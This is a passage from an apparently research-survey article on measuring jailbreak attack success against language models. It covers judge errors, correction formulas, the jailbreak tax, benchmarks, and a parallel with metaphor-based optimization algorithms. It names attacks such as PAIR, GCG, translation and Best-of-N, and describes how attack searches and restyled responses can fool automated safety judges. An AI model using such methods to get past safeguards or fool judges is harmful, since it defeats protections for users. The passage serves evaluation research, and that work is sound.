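which runs from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse and gets a 4 for specificity and a 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 as a success, so this response passes, but one with two 3s scores exactly 0.5 and fails. The guide tells the judge to treat a response with no specific help as a refusal. It doesn't ask directly whether the answer is correct, so a detailed, confident and wrong answer could get full marks.

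Human judges need a criterion too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge errors, labelers rated whether the target model tried to comply, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would not run. Someone rating usefulness might not have counted the same code as harmful. An automated judge can therefore agree closely with one set of human labels and poorly with another.

### From first place to last

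Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks using three judges: a keyword list, the classifier published with Generation Exploitation, and the model Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT guide. The table gives each attack's mean ASR over three targets, in percent. Each mean covers 150 combinations of goal and target.

| Attack | Keyword list | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT guide |
|---|---|---|---|
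| Translation | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| In-context attack | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

Translation ranks first under the keyword list and the classifier, and last under Qwen3. The researchers found the reason when they read the 50 Vicuna responses that went to the classifier. In 31 of them, the target had translated the request back into English, apparently because it took translation to be the task. A translated request contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword list counts it as a successful attack. It also offers no help, so the StrongREJECT guide treats it as a refusal.

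The classifier's errors are more surprising. It passed 40 of the 50 Vicuna responses, but only 19 were not translations, so it must have passed at least 21 translations. This may be because it was trained on pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a restated harmful request may closely resemble a harmful answer.

Souly and colleagues had run into a similar problem two years earlier. Another team had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the responses were mostly empty or incoherent.

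The three judges differ in their criteria, not just in strictness. The classifier passed no DeepInception responses, while Qwen3 passed responses on 37.3% of the goals. Qwen3 also gave the in-context attack a slightly higher success rate than the keyword list did, so it must have passed some responses that contained a refusal phrase.

The Qwen3 column isn't ground truth either, because nobody checked this judge systematically against human labels. The same model also guided PAIR's search and wrote the persuasive prompts, which ranked first in that column with 100% on Vicuna. When an attack produced several responses, the judges didn't always base their verdicts on the same one. The evidence against translation is stronger than the evidence for the rest of the ranking, because someone read the responses.

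Changing the model behind a judge can matter as much as changing the method. Davis and colleagues asked three small models the same yes-or-no question about compliance. The reported ASR of I-GCG, a variant of GCG, was 6%, 10% or 88%, depending on which model judged. PAIR scored higher than I-GCG with two of the judge models and lower with the third. But each judge model also guided its own run of the attack, so part of the 82-point spread may come from differences in the responses being judged.

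### How judge errors change a success rate

Suppose an attack gets one response per goal, and let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. Real successes make up a share $\alpha$ of the responses, and the judge passes a fraction TPR of them. Real failures make up the other $1-\alpha$, and the judge passes a fraction FPR of those. The expected ASR is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

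Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two targets and still make one look safer. Suppose both targets have $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge labels 80% of the responses from each correctly. On target A, its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.30, so the expected ASR is $0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60$. On target B, its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so the expected ASR is $0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46$, a 14-point difference that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

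A judge whose error rates differ between attacks can also reverse their ranking. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 50% of goals, and the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on its responses. Its expected ASR is then 46%. A worse attack, with a true success rate of 40%, would have an expected ASR of 54% if the judge had a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on its responses.

If a judge has the same error rates for both attacks, it preserves their expected order. The difference between their expected ASRs is $(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(\alpha_A - \alpha_B)$. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 6. For one-shot comparisons, a mediocre judge with the same error rates for both attacks can therefore be better than a more accurate judge whose error rates differ between them.

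In practice, judges' errors are often uneven. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared its automated judge with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The judge counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. It missed 33% of successes in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. If attacks on a model truly succeeded 50% of the time in both areas, these misses alone would lower the measured success rate to about 34% in biology and 44% in cybersecurity.

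Judges' errors also vary with the target model and the style of its responses. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of responses raised the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered responses to fool the judges, some judges labeled every harmful response safe. Sensitivity to style is a particular problem for comparing attacks, because many attacks change the style of the target's responses.

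Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and a small StrongREJECT classifier, on about 5.3 million responses. The judges' success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. Without human labels, the comparison doesn't show which judge was wrong. Even if each judge had constant error rates, the gap would vary somewhat between attacks because their true success rates differ.

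### Correcting a measured rate

If TPR and FPR are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate. With $m$ for the measured rate,

$$\alpha = \frac{m - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. For targets A and B above, it gives $(0.60-0.30)/0.60$ and $(0.46-0.16)/0.60$, which are both 0.5.

The error rates have to come from human-labeled responses. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the estimated TPR is the share of human-labeled successes that the judge marks as successful, and the estimated FPR is the share of human-labeled failures that it marks as successful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the labeling effort that shortens the interval.

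The correction fails when TPR equals FPR. The judge then passes successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts carry no information and the formula divides by zero. When the two rates are close, the correction is unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, an error of 2 points in the measured rate changes the corrected rate by 20 points. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a negative success rate when the measured rate is 1% and the FPR is 2.3%.

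A judge's error rates on one attack or target may also be wrong for another. If researchers estimated a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on target A and used them to correct target B's measured success rate of 46%, they would get 27% instead of the correct 50%, which would make the comparison worse than leaving the 46% uncorrected.

A low measured success rate can be misleading when the judge misses many successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, found a judge that caught only about a fifth of the problem types. Suppose a jailbreak judge has a TPR of 0.2 and never marks a failure as a success, and 5 of 50 responses are real successes. There is a 33% chance that the judge misses all five. The measured rate would then be 0%, and the correction would leave it at 0%, although the attack worked on 10% of the goals.

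Even a published margin of error can be too small. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an attack that runs over long conversations, estimates that its judge has an FPR of 0.12 and misses 15% of real successes, and derives an ASR error of about ±2.5 percentage points. By the formula for expected ASR, the error is that small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. If the true rate were 90%, the measured rate would be about 12 points too low.

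### How search exploits a judge

If an attack gets many tries, even a judge with a low false positive rate can report a high ASR for an attack that never works. Suppose every response on a goal is a failure and the judge wrongly passes 2% of failures, independently of one another. The chance that it passes at least one of 100 responses is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

The attack would have an expected ASR of 2% under a one-shot rule and 87% under a best-of-100 rule. For the best-of-100 figure to be no higher than 5%, the judge could mistake only about one failure in 2,000 for a success.

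Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A judge may repeatedly misread responses for some goals and never for others. If the 2% average came from a 10% error rate on a fifth of the goals and no errors on the rest, the best-of-100 ASR would be about 20%. Error rates for single responses therefore aren't enough to correct a best-of-K rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking the whole procedure, including how it selects among responses.

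*A Coin Flip for Safety* has evidence of how many reported successes are false. Its researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both unmodified and with four attacks. People then labeled 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT classifier had passed, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts are clear.)

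In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward. They multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its judge-passed responses that people confirmed as harmful. This makes sense if an attack stops at the first response the judge passes. But if the judge passed ten responses on a goal, and each independently had a 20% chance of being harmful, at least one would be harmful 89% of the time. The correction also leaves out successes that the judge missed, because nobody labeled the responses it rejected. Best-of-N's last place is therefore less certain than the finding that its original score was inflated.

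When the judge's scores guide an attack's search, the attack keeps any prompt that scores well, whether the response is harmful or the judge is wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidate prompts, one gets a harmful response and ten get harmless responses that the judge passes. The search will find one of those ten first about ten times in eleven. If it then builds on that prompt, it will probably get more responses with the same misleading feature. When the same judge grades the final result, as in *ATTCK-R*, nothing in the experiment would reveal the mistake.

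There is less evidence that searches actually exploit a judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks throughout their runs, including a version of GCG that tries to maximize a judge's score. Neither the human ratings of harm nor the judges' scores rose consistently. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses to this version of GCG, the judge JailJudge would rank a random harmful response above a random harmless one only 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 64% for ordinary GCG. We would expect this difference if the search exploited judges' errors, but it could have other explanations.

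Using a different judge for the final verdict helps only if it makes different mistakes. The same study tested four judges and looked at responses that three of them had mislabeled. On these responses, the remaining judge's accuracy dropped sharply, in one case to 17%. It would have stayed about the same if the judges' errors were independent. A majority vote among such judges can therefore be wrong even when nearly all of them agree.

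### How closely judges match people

Judges do much better in some other tests. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, JADES agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses that included refusals, compared with 89.5% for the StrongREJECT guide and 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier. On another 330 responses with the refusals removed, JADES agreed with the human labels 95.2% of the time.

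High accuracy is easy to reach on the second set, because only 73 of the 330 responses were successes and a judge that rejected everything would have scored 78%. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time there, yet more than a third of the responses it marked as successes were failures. The people who built each set also invented one of the judges, so their idea of success may have favored their own judge. But JADES came first on both sets, including the one its inventors didn't build.

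*A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges to be little better than chance, probably largely because of how it chose responses. Every response had already passed one judge, so the sample left out most of the obvious refusals, and every harmless response in it had already been misjudged at least once. The result is a good reason to be careful with doubtful successes, but it doesn't show that judges guess at random over all the responses to an attack.

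The accuracy of a scoring guide also depends on the model that applies it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Souly and colleagues found that StrongREJECT scores differed from human scores by 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Davis and colleagues gave the guide to three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and got average differences of 0.24 to 0.39 on the benchmark's human-labeled responses. A paper that cites the original validation but uses a smaller model may therefore have a much less accurate judge than its readers assume.

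Davis and colleagues propose a more cautious judge. A model reconstructs the request from the response alone. In a separate call, the model writes five decoys that resemble the original request but ask for something different. The model then compares the reconstruction with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original request, or neither. The response passes if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

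This method almost never counted a refusal as a success, but it missed many real successes, mostly because the response didn't reveal enough of the request. Its ASRs are therefore probably too low. It could also be unfair to an attack that tends to produce incomplete but harmful answers.

A judge can agree with people often and still have a high false positive rate. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared a GPT judge and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, with human labels on responses from five models. Llama Guard agreed with people more often than the GPT judge did, but it had a much higher false positive rate because it labeled many harmless answers harmful. This can happen when most of the responses are harmful. If 80% were, a judge that labeled every response harmful would agree with people 80% of the time and have a false positive rate of 100%.

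As judges in *Say It Differently* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 both did well on clearly harmful instructions, but GPT-4.1 missed more cases of subtle harm, such as persuasive misinformation. The researchers still chose GPT-4.1 as their main judge to avoid bias, because many of their targets were Qwen models.

A judge used to compare attacks mainly has to rank them correctly. Souly and colleagues ranked attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo by human scores and by each judge's scores. The rank correlation with the human order was 0.90 for the StrongREJECT classifier, 0.85 for the guide and 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier. For keyword matching it was −0.39, so attacks that scored higher under keyword matching tended to get lower scores from people.

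### Do jailbroken answers work?

Souly and colleagues suspected that the attacks best at preventing refusals also made the target model less capable. They tested this by applying attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions, which GPT-4o would answer without an attack. The attacks that prevented the most refusals on harmful requests tended to lower its accuracy the most.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on models that really did refuse. Judging whether dangerous instructions would work takes expertise, so they used questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions in mathematics and biology, for instance by training them to, and then used eight attacks to get past the refusals. If $U_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's accuracy and $U_{\text{jail}}$ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it doesn't refuse, the jailbreak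 tax is

$$\frac{U_{\text{base}} - U_{\text{jail}}}{U_{\text{base}}}.$$

A drop from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. Attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes. Showing the model many example exchanges reduced its accuracy only slightly, while PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the prompt, caused large losses of up to 92% in mathematics. Part of that loss may come from changes to the questions. The researchers told the helper model to leave the question alone, but if it changed a number anyway, even sound reasoning would lead to the wrong answer.

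A tax this large can change which attack is better. Suppose the original model answers 90% of questions correctly, attack A gets past 90% of refusals with a tax of 80%, and attack B gets past 60% with no tax. Attack A then produces a correct answer on about 16% of the questions and attack B on 54%, although A has the higher ASR under any judge that checks only for refusals.

The jailbreak tax is smaller for more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 attacks on five Claude models with multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy under attack, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost 7.7%. More capable models were better at decoding the ciphers that most of these attacks used. For each attack, the researchers kept the best of ten ways of asking. A determined attacker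 would do the same, but a casual attacker would see a larger loss.

Multiple-choice questions may also understate the loss on longer tasks. The tax was higher on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. It would be unwise for developers to rely on bad answers for protection, or for researchers to assume that every detailed answer is good.

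Correctness hardly matters for some harms. For example, a threatening letter can cause harm without containing any accurate facts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore advise against using one definition of success for every type of harm.

### The case for automated judges

Researchers use automated judges despite these faults because there are often too many responses for people to label. At 30 seconds per response, one person would need more than 20 working years to label the 5.3 million responses in the study by Beyer and colleagues. An attack that uses a judge's score at every step would be too slow to be practical if it had to wait for a person each time.

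Human judges are also expensive. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people rate each of 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response. At that rate, scoring a dozen attacks on all 313 of their requests, or about 3,750 responses, would cost almost $7,000. Their automated judge could score the same number in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar.

Human labels are imperfect too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* had nine people label the same 40 responses. Their reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but only 0.54 on whether a response legitimized harm and 0.63 on whether it enabled harm. A single person then labeled the rest of the 859 responses, so the rate of disagreement on those is unknown. Other studies report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for *ATTCK-R*, 0.80 for *AI Security Leaderboard* and 0.94 for *Say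 It Differently*. These studies gave labelers different responses and instructions, so the figures don't show which team was most careful.

Beyer and colleagues criticize current judges but acknowledge that language is ambiguous, that no set of rules will cover every case, and that researchers keep improving both their definitions and their judges. They recommend that anyone who introduces a new attack or defense check a small sample of responses by hand, for example 100. This would quickly have exposed the problem with the translation attack.

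However, a sample of 100 is too small to correct a best-of-100 rate. If a judge wrongly passes 2 of 100 failed responses, the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. With 100 independent tries per goal, an attack that never works could then appear to succeed on anywhere from about a fifth of the goals to nearly all of them. A more efficient check is for a person to read the response that the judge counted as a success on each goal. With 200 goals, that person reads at most 200 responses, even if the attack generated 20,000.

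## What the optimization field tried, and what changed

Optimization researchers have complained about weak rivals, unequal tuning and biased tests since at least the mid-1990s, though they rarely have to argue about judges. They have tried to make comparisons fairer with editorial rules, shared tests, written guidelines and software that designs algorithms automatically.

The most public attempt was an open letter to journal editors, published in *Swarm Intelligence* in 2022. Its eight lead authors included Dorigo, Stützle, Sörensen, Campelo and Aranha. More than 90 researchers signed it, including Glover, Lones and Hansen.

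The signatories made four charges. They wrote that anyone can invent a metaphor, and that the finished algorithm often doesn't follow it. They also wrote that new names hide old ideas and make methods hard to compare. They called the experiments unfair, for instance because inventors ran a new method on a recent computer and competing methods on older ones. Finally, they accused inventors of avoiding expert reviewers by sending papers to journals about the metaphor's subject. Campelo and Aranha, in *Lessons from the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary*, describe a "COVID-19 optimisation algorithm" that a biomedical informatics journal published although it addressed no biomedical problem. Its inventors argued, in effect, that the world needed an efficient optimizer because the disease was overloading hospitals.

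The letter asked editors to reject new metaphor-based methods unless authors described the method in standard terms, showed that it adds something useful and new, gave a sound scientific reason for the metaphor, and compared the method fairly with the best existing ones. *The Paradox of Success in Evolutionary and Bioinspired Optimization* (Molina, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) quotes these four conditions in full.

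These conditions allow metaphors, and inventors can do the required analysis themselves. Biogeography-based optimization, for example, takes its vocabulary from the way species spread between habitats. As Camacho-Villalón, Stützle and Dorigo note in *Beyond metaphors* (2026), the algorithm's inventors later showed that it generalizes a genetic algorithm with a standard form of recombination.

### What editors changed

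Some journals already had such rules, so the letter was partly a request that others follow them. The *Journal of Heuristics* had a policy by 2015, *Swarm Intelligence* by 2016 and *ACM Transactions on Evolutionary Learning and Optimization* by 2021. Campelo and Aranha also list *Evolutionary Computation* and *4OR*. All five warn authors to describe their contributions in standard terms, without metaphors. The editors of *4OR* also refuse "disguised variants of known methods" that lack adequate validation.

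The Journal of Heuristics' *Policies on Heuristic Search* are much more detailed. Authors may use a metaphor to stimulate their own ideas, but they must then describe the method in ordinary language, calling a solution a "solution" rather than a harmony or a bat. "Metaphors are cheap and easy to come by," the editors write. They also want authors to split a method into components, measure what each contributes, and tune on one set of problems but test on another. They see no value in showing that one procedure beat another unless the authors can offer some insight into why. A jailbreak paper that reported only a higher ASR would not meet that standard.

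In August 2016 the journal broke its own policy by publishing a paper on a method named "Flying Elephants", because the guest editors of a special issue didn't know about the policy. Laguna (2016), in *Editor's Note on the MIC 2013 Special Issue*, took the blame, but he considered the content solid and thought the journal would probably have accepted it under another name. The method's authors had said that the name had nothing to do with biology. A silly name is therefore a poor guide to a method's quality.

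Algorithms without metaphorical names can have the same problems. *BMR and BWR* (2024) repeats the complaint about metaphors, then presents two more named algorithms as "metaphor-free". The inventors of the Runge Kutta optimizer had used the same label, and that optimizer is center-biased. The rules on components and testing therefore seem more important than the rule on vocabulary, although the vocabulary rule is much easier for an editor to enforce.

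At least two journals have continued to discourage metaphor-based methods. EURO, the association of European operational research societies, circulated a call for papers for two special issues after a 2024 conference. It stated that the *Journal of Heuristics* and *International Transactions in Operational Research* were "not interested in metaphor-based or bestial metaheuristics", apart from well-established ones. Other journals seem more welcoming. A description of SPECIES's *Swarm and Evolutionary Computation*, for example, lists the firefly algorithm and harmony search among its topics. But that list isn't an acceptance policy, and Molina and colleagues prepared their critical review for the same journal.

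### Shared tests and open results

Another remedy is to have everyone use the same test problems. The best-known suite on the COCO platform is Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking (BBOB), which has the 24 functions on which Vermetten and colleagues ran their 294 implementations. COCO fixes the functions, the numbers of dimensions, the target values and the way of counting evaluations. Each function comes in many versions with the optimum in different places. Researchers can also add their results to a public archive, so the inventor of a new method can compare it with recorded runs of well over a hundred others without reimplementing those methods.

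With homemade test problems, by contrast, the inventor has to run every rival algorithm, since nobody else has results on those problems. LaTorre and colleagues think the community should give no credit to such comparisons when a standard suite exists. They make exceptions for real-world problems and for types of problem nobody has studied before, as long as the authors share the test problems.

The newer suites also rotate many functions, because some algorithms do well only when they can improve one coordinate at a time. Take the function $x^2 + 100y^2$. A method that finds the best $x$ and then the best $y$ reaches the minimum in two steps. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the same function becomes

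$$50.5x^2 + 50.5y^2 - 99xy.$$

For a given $y$, the best $x$ is now $\tfrac{99}{101}y$, or about $0.98y$, and for a given $x$, the best $y$ is $\tfrac{99}{101}x$. Each step therefore cuts the distance to the minimum by only about 2%, so reducing it tenfold takes about 115 steps. The valley has the same shape as before, so a method that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, such as CMA-ES, does equally well on both versions.

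A shared suite stops inventors from picking functions that suit their own method, but it doesn't stop them from tuning to the functions everyone uses. Moving the optimum makes memorizing its location useless, but the 24 basic shapes stay the same. If hundreds of teams tune their methods to those shapes and publish only the winners, those methods will probably look better on BBOB than on new problems.

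A suite can also represent real problems badly. Molina and colleagues cite a survey of practitioners whose problems often had noise, constraints or unknown optima, which artificial tests don't always include. Rankings can also change from one test to another. LaTorre and colleagues describe a comparison on classic functions in which cuckoo search and differential evolution did best and the artificial bee colony algorithm did worst, although the bee algorithm came first on a different problem.

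People also don't always use good tests when they exist. According to LaTorre and colleagues, test suites with shifted optima have been available since 2005. All the center-biased methods Kůdela found are newer, so their inventors could have discovered the bias with a public test.

### Guidelines for a fair comparison

LaTorre and colleagues also published guidelines on four subjects: the choice of test problems and rivals, the statistics, the analysis of components, and the reasons why anyone should want the new algorithm. Their advice on statistics deals with a mistake that is easy to make. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as ten rivals, and a researcher compares it with each of them at the usual 5% significance level. If the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be

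$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

The guidelines therefore call for a correction when a paper makes several comparisons. They also advise against tests that assume normally distributed results unless the authors have checked that assumption.

Practice seems to have improved most in statistical testing. Molina and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the guidelines, write that it has become standard in the literature. But a significance test only shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An algorithm biased toward the center of the search space can still outperform others with a very low p-value on test functions whose optimum is at the center.

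Analyzing an algorithm's components is more work but more informative. LaTorre and colleagues give the example of MOS-SOCO2011, which combines differential evolution with a local search method. Its designers reported results for the combination and for each part alone. The combination solved 14 functions to the maximum precision, while differential evolution solved one and the local search solved four. The two parts clearly helped each other, which comparing the combination only with other algorithms could not have shown.

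*Loop-Extrusion Linkage* (2026), named after a process that folds DNA into loops, applied the same idea to its own method, with less flattering results. With 10,000 evaluations, the full method won on three of six functions. With 50,000, simpler versions of it and established baselines typically did better. The paper presents the work as a study of which components contribute rather than as a victory for the method. It is only one paper, but it does much of what the critics asked for, even though its method has a biological name.

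Other researchers also have to be able to repeat the experiments. In *Metaheuristics "In the Large"*, Swan, Adriaensen and colleagues (2020) say they know of only one replication study in the field, and its results were ten times worse than the original claims. They blame vague descriptions, unavailable code and a habit of writing everything from scratch, which tempts researchers because most metaheuristics are easy to program in a basic form.

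### Letting a program choose the parts

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues want to go further and replace manual design of metaheuristics with automatic design. This requires a library of interchangeable pieces of code, such as several ways to choose parents or several update rules. A template specifies which kinds of piece an algorithm needs and how they may fit together. A configuration tool then searches for the combination and settings that work best on a set of training problems.

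Even a small library allows many algorithms. A template with four slots and five options for each slot gives $5^4 = 625$ combinations, even before counting different numerical settings. Testing all of them on 50 problems would take 31,250 runs. Tools such as irace reduce the number of runs by racing the candidates. They test many candidates on a few problems, drop those that are clearly worse, and test the rest on more problems. If a race cut the 625 candidates to 100 after five problems and to 20 after twenty problems, then tested those 20 on the remaining problems, it would need 5,225 runs.

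In such a system, a new combination is just another setting of the template, so it doesn't need its own name or animal metaphor. Researchers can also change one part of an algorithm and keep the rest fixed. This could show whether the firefly algorithm's distance-dependent pull is useful. Comparing the whole algorithm with PSO can't isolate the pull's effect, because the two also differ in other ways.

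It can still be hard to tell how much each component contributes. Suppose a basic algorithm scores 0.40. Adding either restarts or a new update rule raises the score to 0.50, and adding both raises it to 0.52. Each component raises the basic algorithm's score by 0.10, but removing either one from the full version lowers the score by only 0.02. Researchers who compared only the full version with the basic one might credit the whole gain of 0.12 to the update rule in their paper's title. These amounts would probably also vary by type of problem, so a useful answer has to include where a component helps and what it was combined with.

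Automatic design has limits. A configuration tool finds a combination that works without showing why it works. It can only use ideas that people have put in its library, and it can overfit its training problems, as happened with the center-biased programs that a language model wrote.

The evidence for automatic design also comes largely from its developers. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues write that it has proved particularly effective at producing state-of-the-art implementations, but all three of them work on an automatic design framework, and Stützle helped create irace. In 2020, Swan and colleagues described automated design as largely the privilege of experts and limited to isolated case studies. Language models may have made it more accessible since then. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues report that some optimizers from LLaMEA, which uses language models to design algorithms, beat state-of-the-art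 baselines.

### Why the new names kept coming

In their 2026 comment, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues conclude that the letter was not enough to reverse the trend and that the number of metaphor-based algorithms has kept growing steadily. All three were lead authors on the letter, so they would have had good reason to report a success. *A survey on pioneering metaheuristic algorithms between 2019 and 2024* (2025) also found new metaheuristics every year and growing momentum, which its authors welcomed.

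Neither source shows what would have happened without the letter. The letter may have slowed the growth or had no effect. To find out, someone could compare journals that adopted a policy with similar journals that didn't, before and after the change.

One possible sign of progress comes from a review of more than a hundred recent studies, 65% of which improved existing algorithms instead of inventing new ones. Molina and colleagues, who cite the review, read this as a shift away from new analogies. But the review covered studies with words like "new", "hybrid" or "improved" in their titles, and a study with "hybrid" or "improved" in its title is more likely to improve an existing method. There is also no earlier figure to compare with the 65%.

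Campelo and Aranha put much of the blame on academic incentives. Researchers need publications, and inventing a new metaphor is a low-effort, low-risk way to get them. At least 40 people had created two or more of the algorithms in their catalog. Inventors write to ask for their algorithms to be listed, although the catalog is meant to make fun of such work. Swan and colleagues add that researchers can earn publications and citations more easily by beating competing methods than by explaining how a method works.

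Jailbreak researchers probably face the same incentives, since they also need publications and a higher ASR is an easy result to present. The main difference is that an unoriginal attack can still reveal a weakness in a model that people use, so a reviewer has a better reason to accept it.

Metaphor-based methods spread partly because of where they were published, a cause that mostly doesn't apply to jailbreak research. Campelo and Aranha found that new methods of this kind appeared mainly in application journals, particularly in engineering, where reviewers may not know the criticism of them. Rules at five optimization journals can do little about papers published elsewhere. Engineers who need an optimizer may choose the one whose name they see most often.

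Jailbreak papers often appear at the main machine-learning and security conferences, so rules set by a few program committees could cover much of the literature. But reviewing at expert venues isn't always strict. ICLR, for example, accepted the fruit fly attack despite its unequal budgets. Many results also circulate as preprints before review, and a conference rule wouldn't stop researchers from citing them.

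Popular algorithms gain citations whether or not they are good. Oskay, in *When Optimization Meets Clickbait*, compares some metaphor-based papers to headlines written to attract clicks. Once a method is well known, new papers cite it as a competing method, and papers that criticize it also add to its citation count. The 2025 survey used citation counts as one criterion for selecting 23 "influential" algorithms, which will probably bring those algorithms more citations.

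This happens with jailbreak attacks too. Researchers still use the original GCG, for example. But attacks become outdated faster than optimization algorithms do. The sphere function never changes, so the grey wolf optimizer will always find its minimum quickly. Developers train new models to resist known attacks, so an attack that worked in 2023 may be useless against a model from 2026. This gives researchers a reason to drop old attacks, but it also creates a steady demand for new papers, because researchers can report a new success rate for every new model.

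Producing a paper takes little time or money in both fields. An inventor can swap one operator in an algorithm, run a few test functions on a laptop and write up the results. A jailbreak paper can take almost as little if the attack is a fixed template and the test set has 50 goals, although a long gradient-based search or thousands of responses from a commercial model take more. Language models that write code and text make both kinds of paper even easier to produce.

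However, a jailbreak researcher can't guarantee a win as easily as an optimization researcher who uses test functions with the optimum at zero. A well-defended target may refuse every request, as GPT-OSS-120B did for half of the attacks that Fang and colleagues ran on it. This check only works if reviewers ask for well-defended targets, because authors can otherwise test on a weakly defended model such as Vicuna.

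## A protocol for comparing attacks

Jailbreak researchers have had shared benchmarks since 2024, much as optimization researchers have BBOB and COCO. These benchmarks fix parts of a comparison, such as the goals and the judge, but usually leave the budget and the baseline to whoever runs the attacks.

### What existing benchmarks settle

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers. It provides 510 goals, 110 of which come with images, and reserves 100 for development and 410 for the final test. Researchers may not tune an attack or a defense on the test goals. *HarmBench* also fixes the length of the target's responses at 512 tokens, because varying this length alone changed some success rates by up to 30%.

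HarmBench does not fix the amount of search each attack uses. It also has the target model always pick the most likely next token, which makes results easier to repeat but rules out sending the same request repeatedly as a baseline.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides 100 harmful goals, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and a public archive of prompts, responses and query counts. The paper compares six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. The selected judge agreed with the experts 90.7% of the time but wrongly marked 11.6% of the harmless examples as jailbreaks, compared with 26.8% for HarmBench's classifier. These rates are averages over a mixed set of examples, so they don't show whether a judge's errors favor one attack over another.

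Chao and colleagues left the attacks unstandardized because they expect attackers to adapt to each defense. Their leaderboard lists query counts, but these can be hard to compare. Against one defended version of Llama 2 7B, an attack based on random search needed 25 queries on average and GCG needed 12.8 million. The random-search attack reused text from earlier searches, and the 25 queries don't seem to include those searches.

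Later projects fill some of these gaps. Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks with the same goals and judge, and He and colleagues compared attacks by the number of calls to the target model. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026), Feiyue Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 measured attacks by ASR alone. Their framework, Security Cube, adds measures such as token use, running time and how well an attack transfers to other models.

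When Feiyue Xu and colleagues tested attacks on Llama 3 8B, CodeAttack used about 889 tokens on average and LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000, or 500 times as many. LLM-Adaptive had the higher ASR on that model, at 97% to CodeAttack's 57.5%. Averaged over ten models, however, their ASRs were only three points apart, because LLM-Adaptive never succeeded on three of the models. Xu and colleagues report token use but don't equalize it across attacks, since they kept each attack's original settings.

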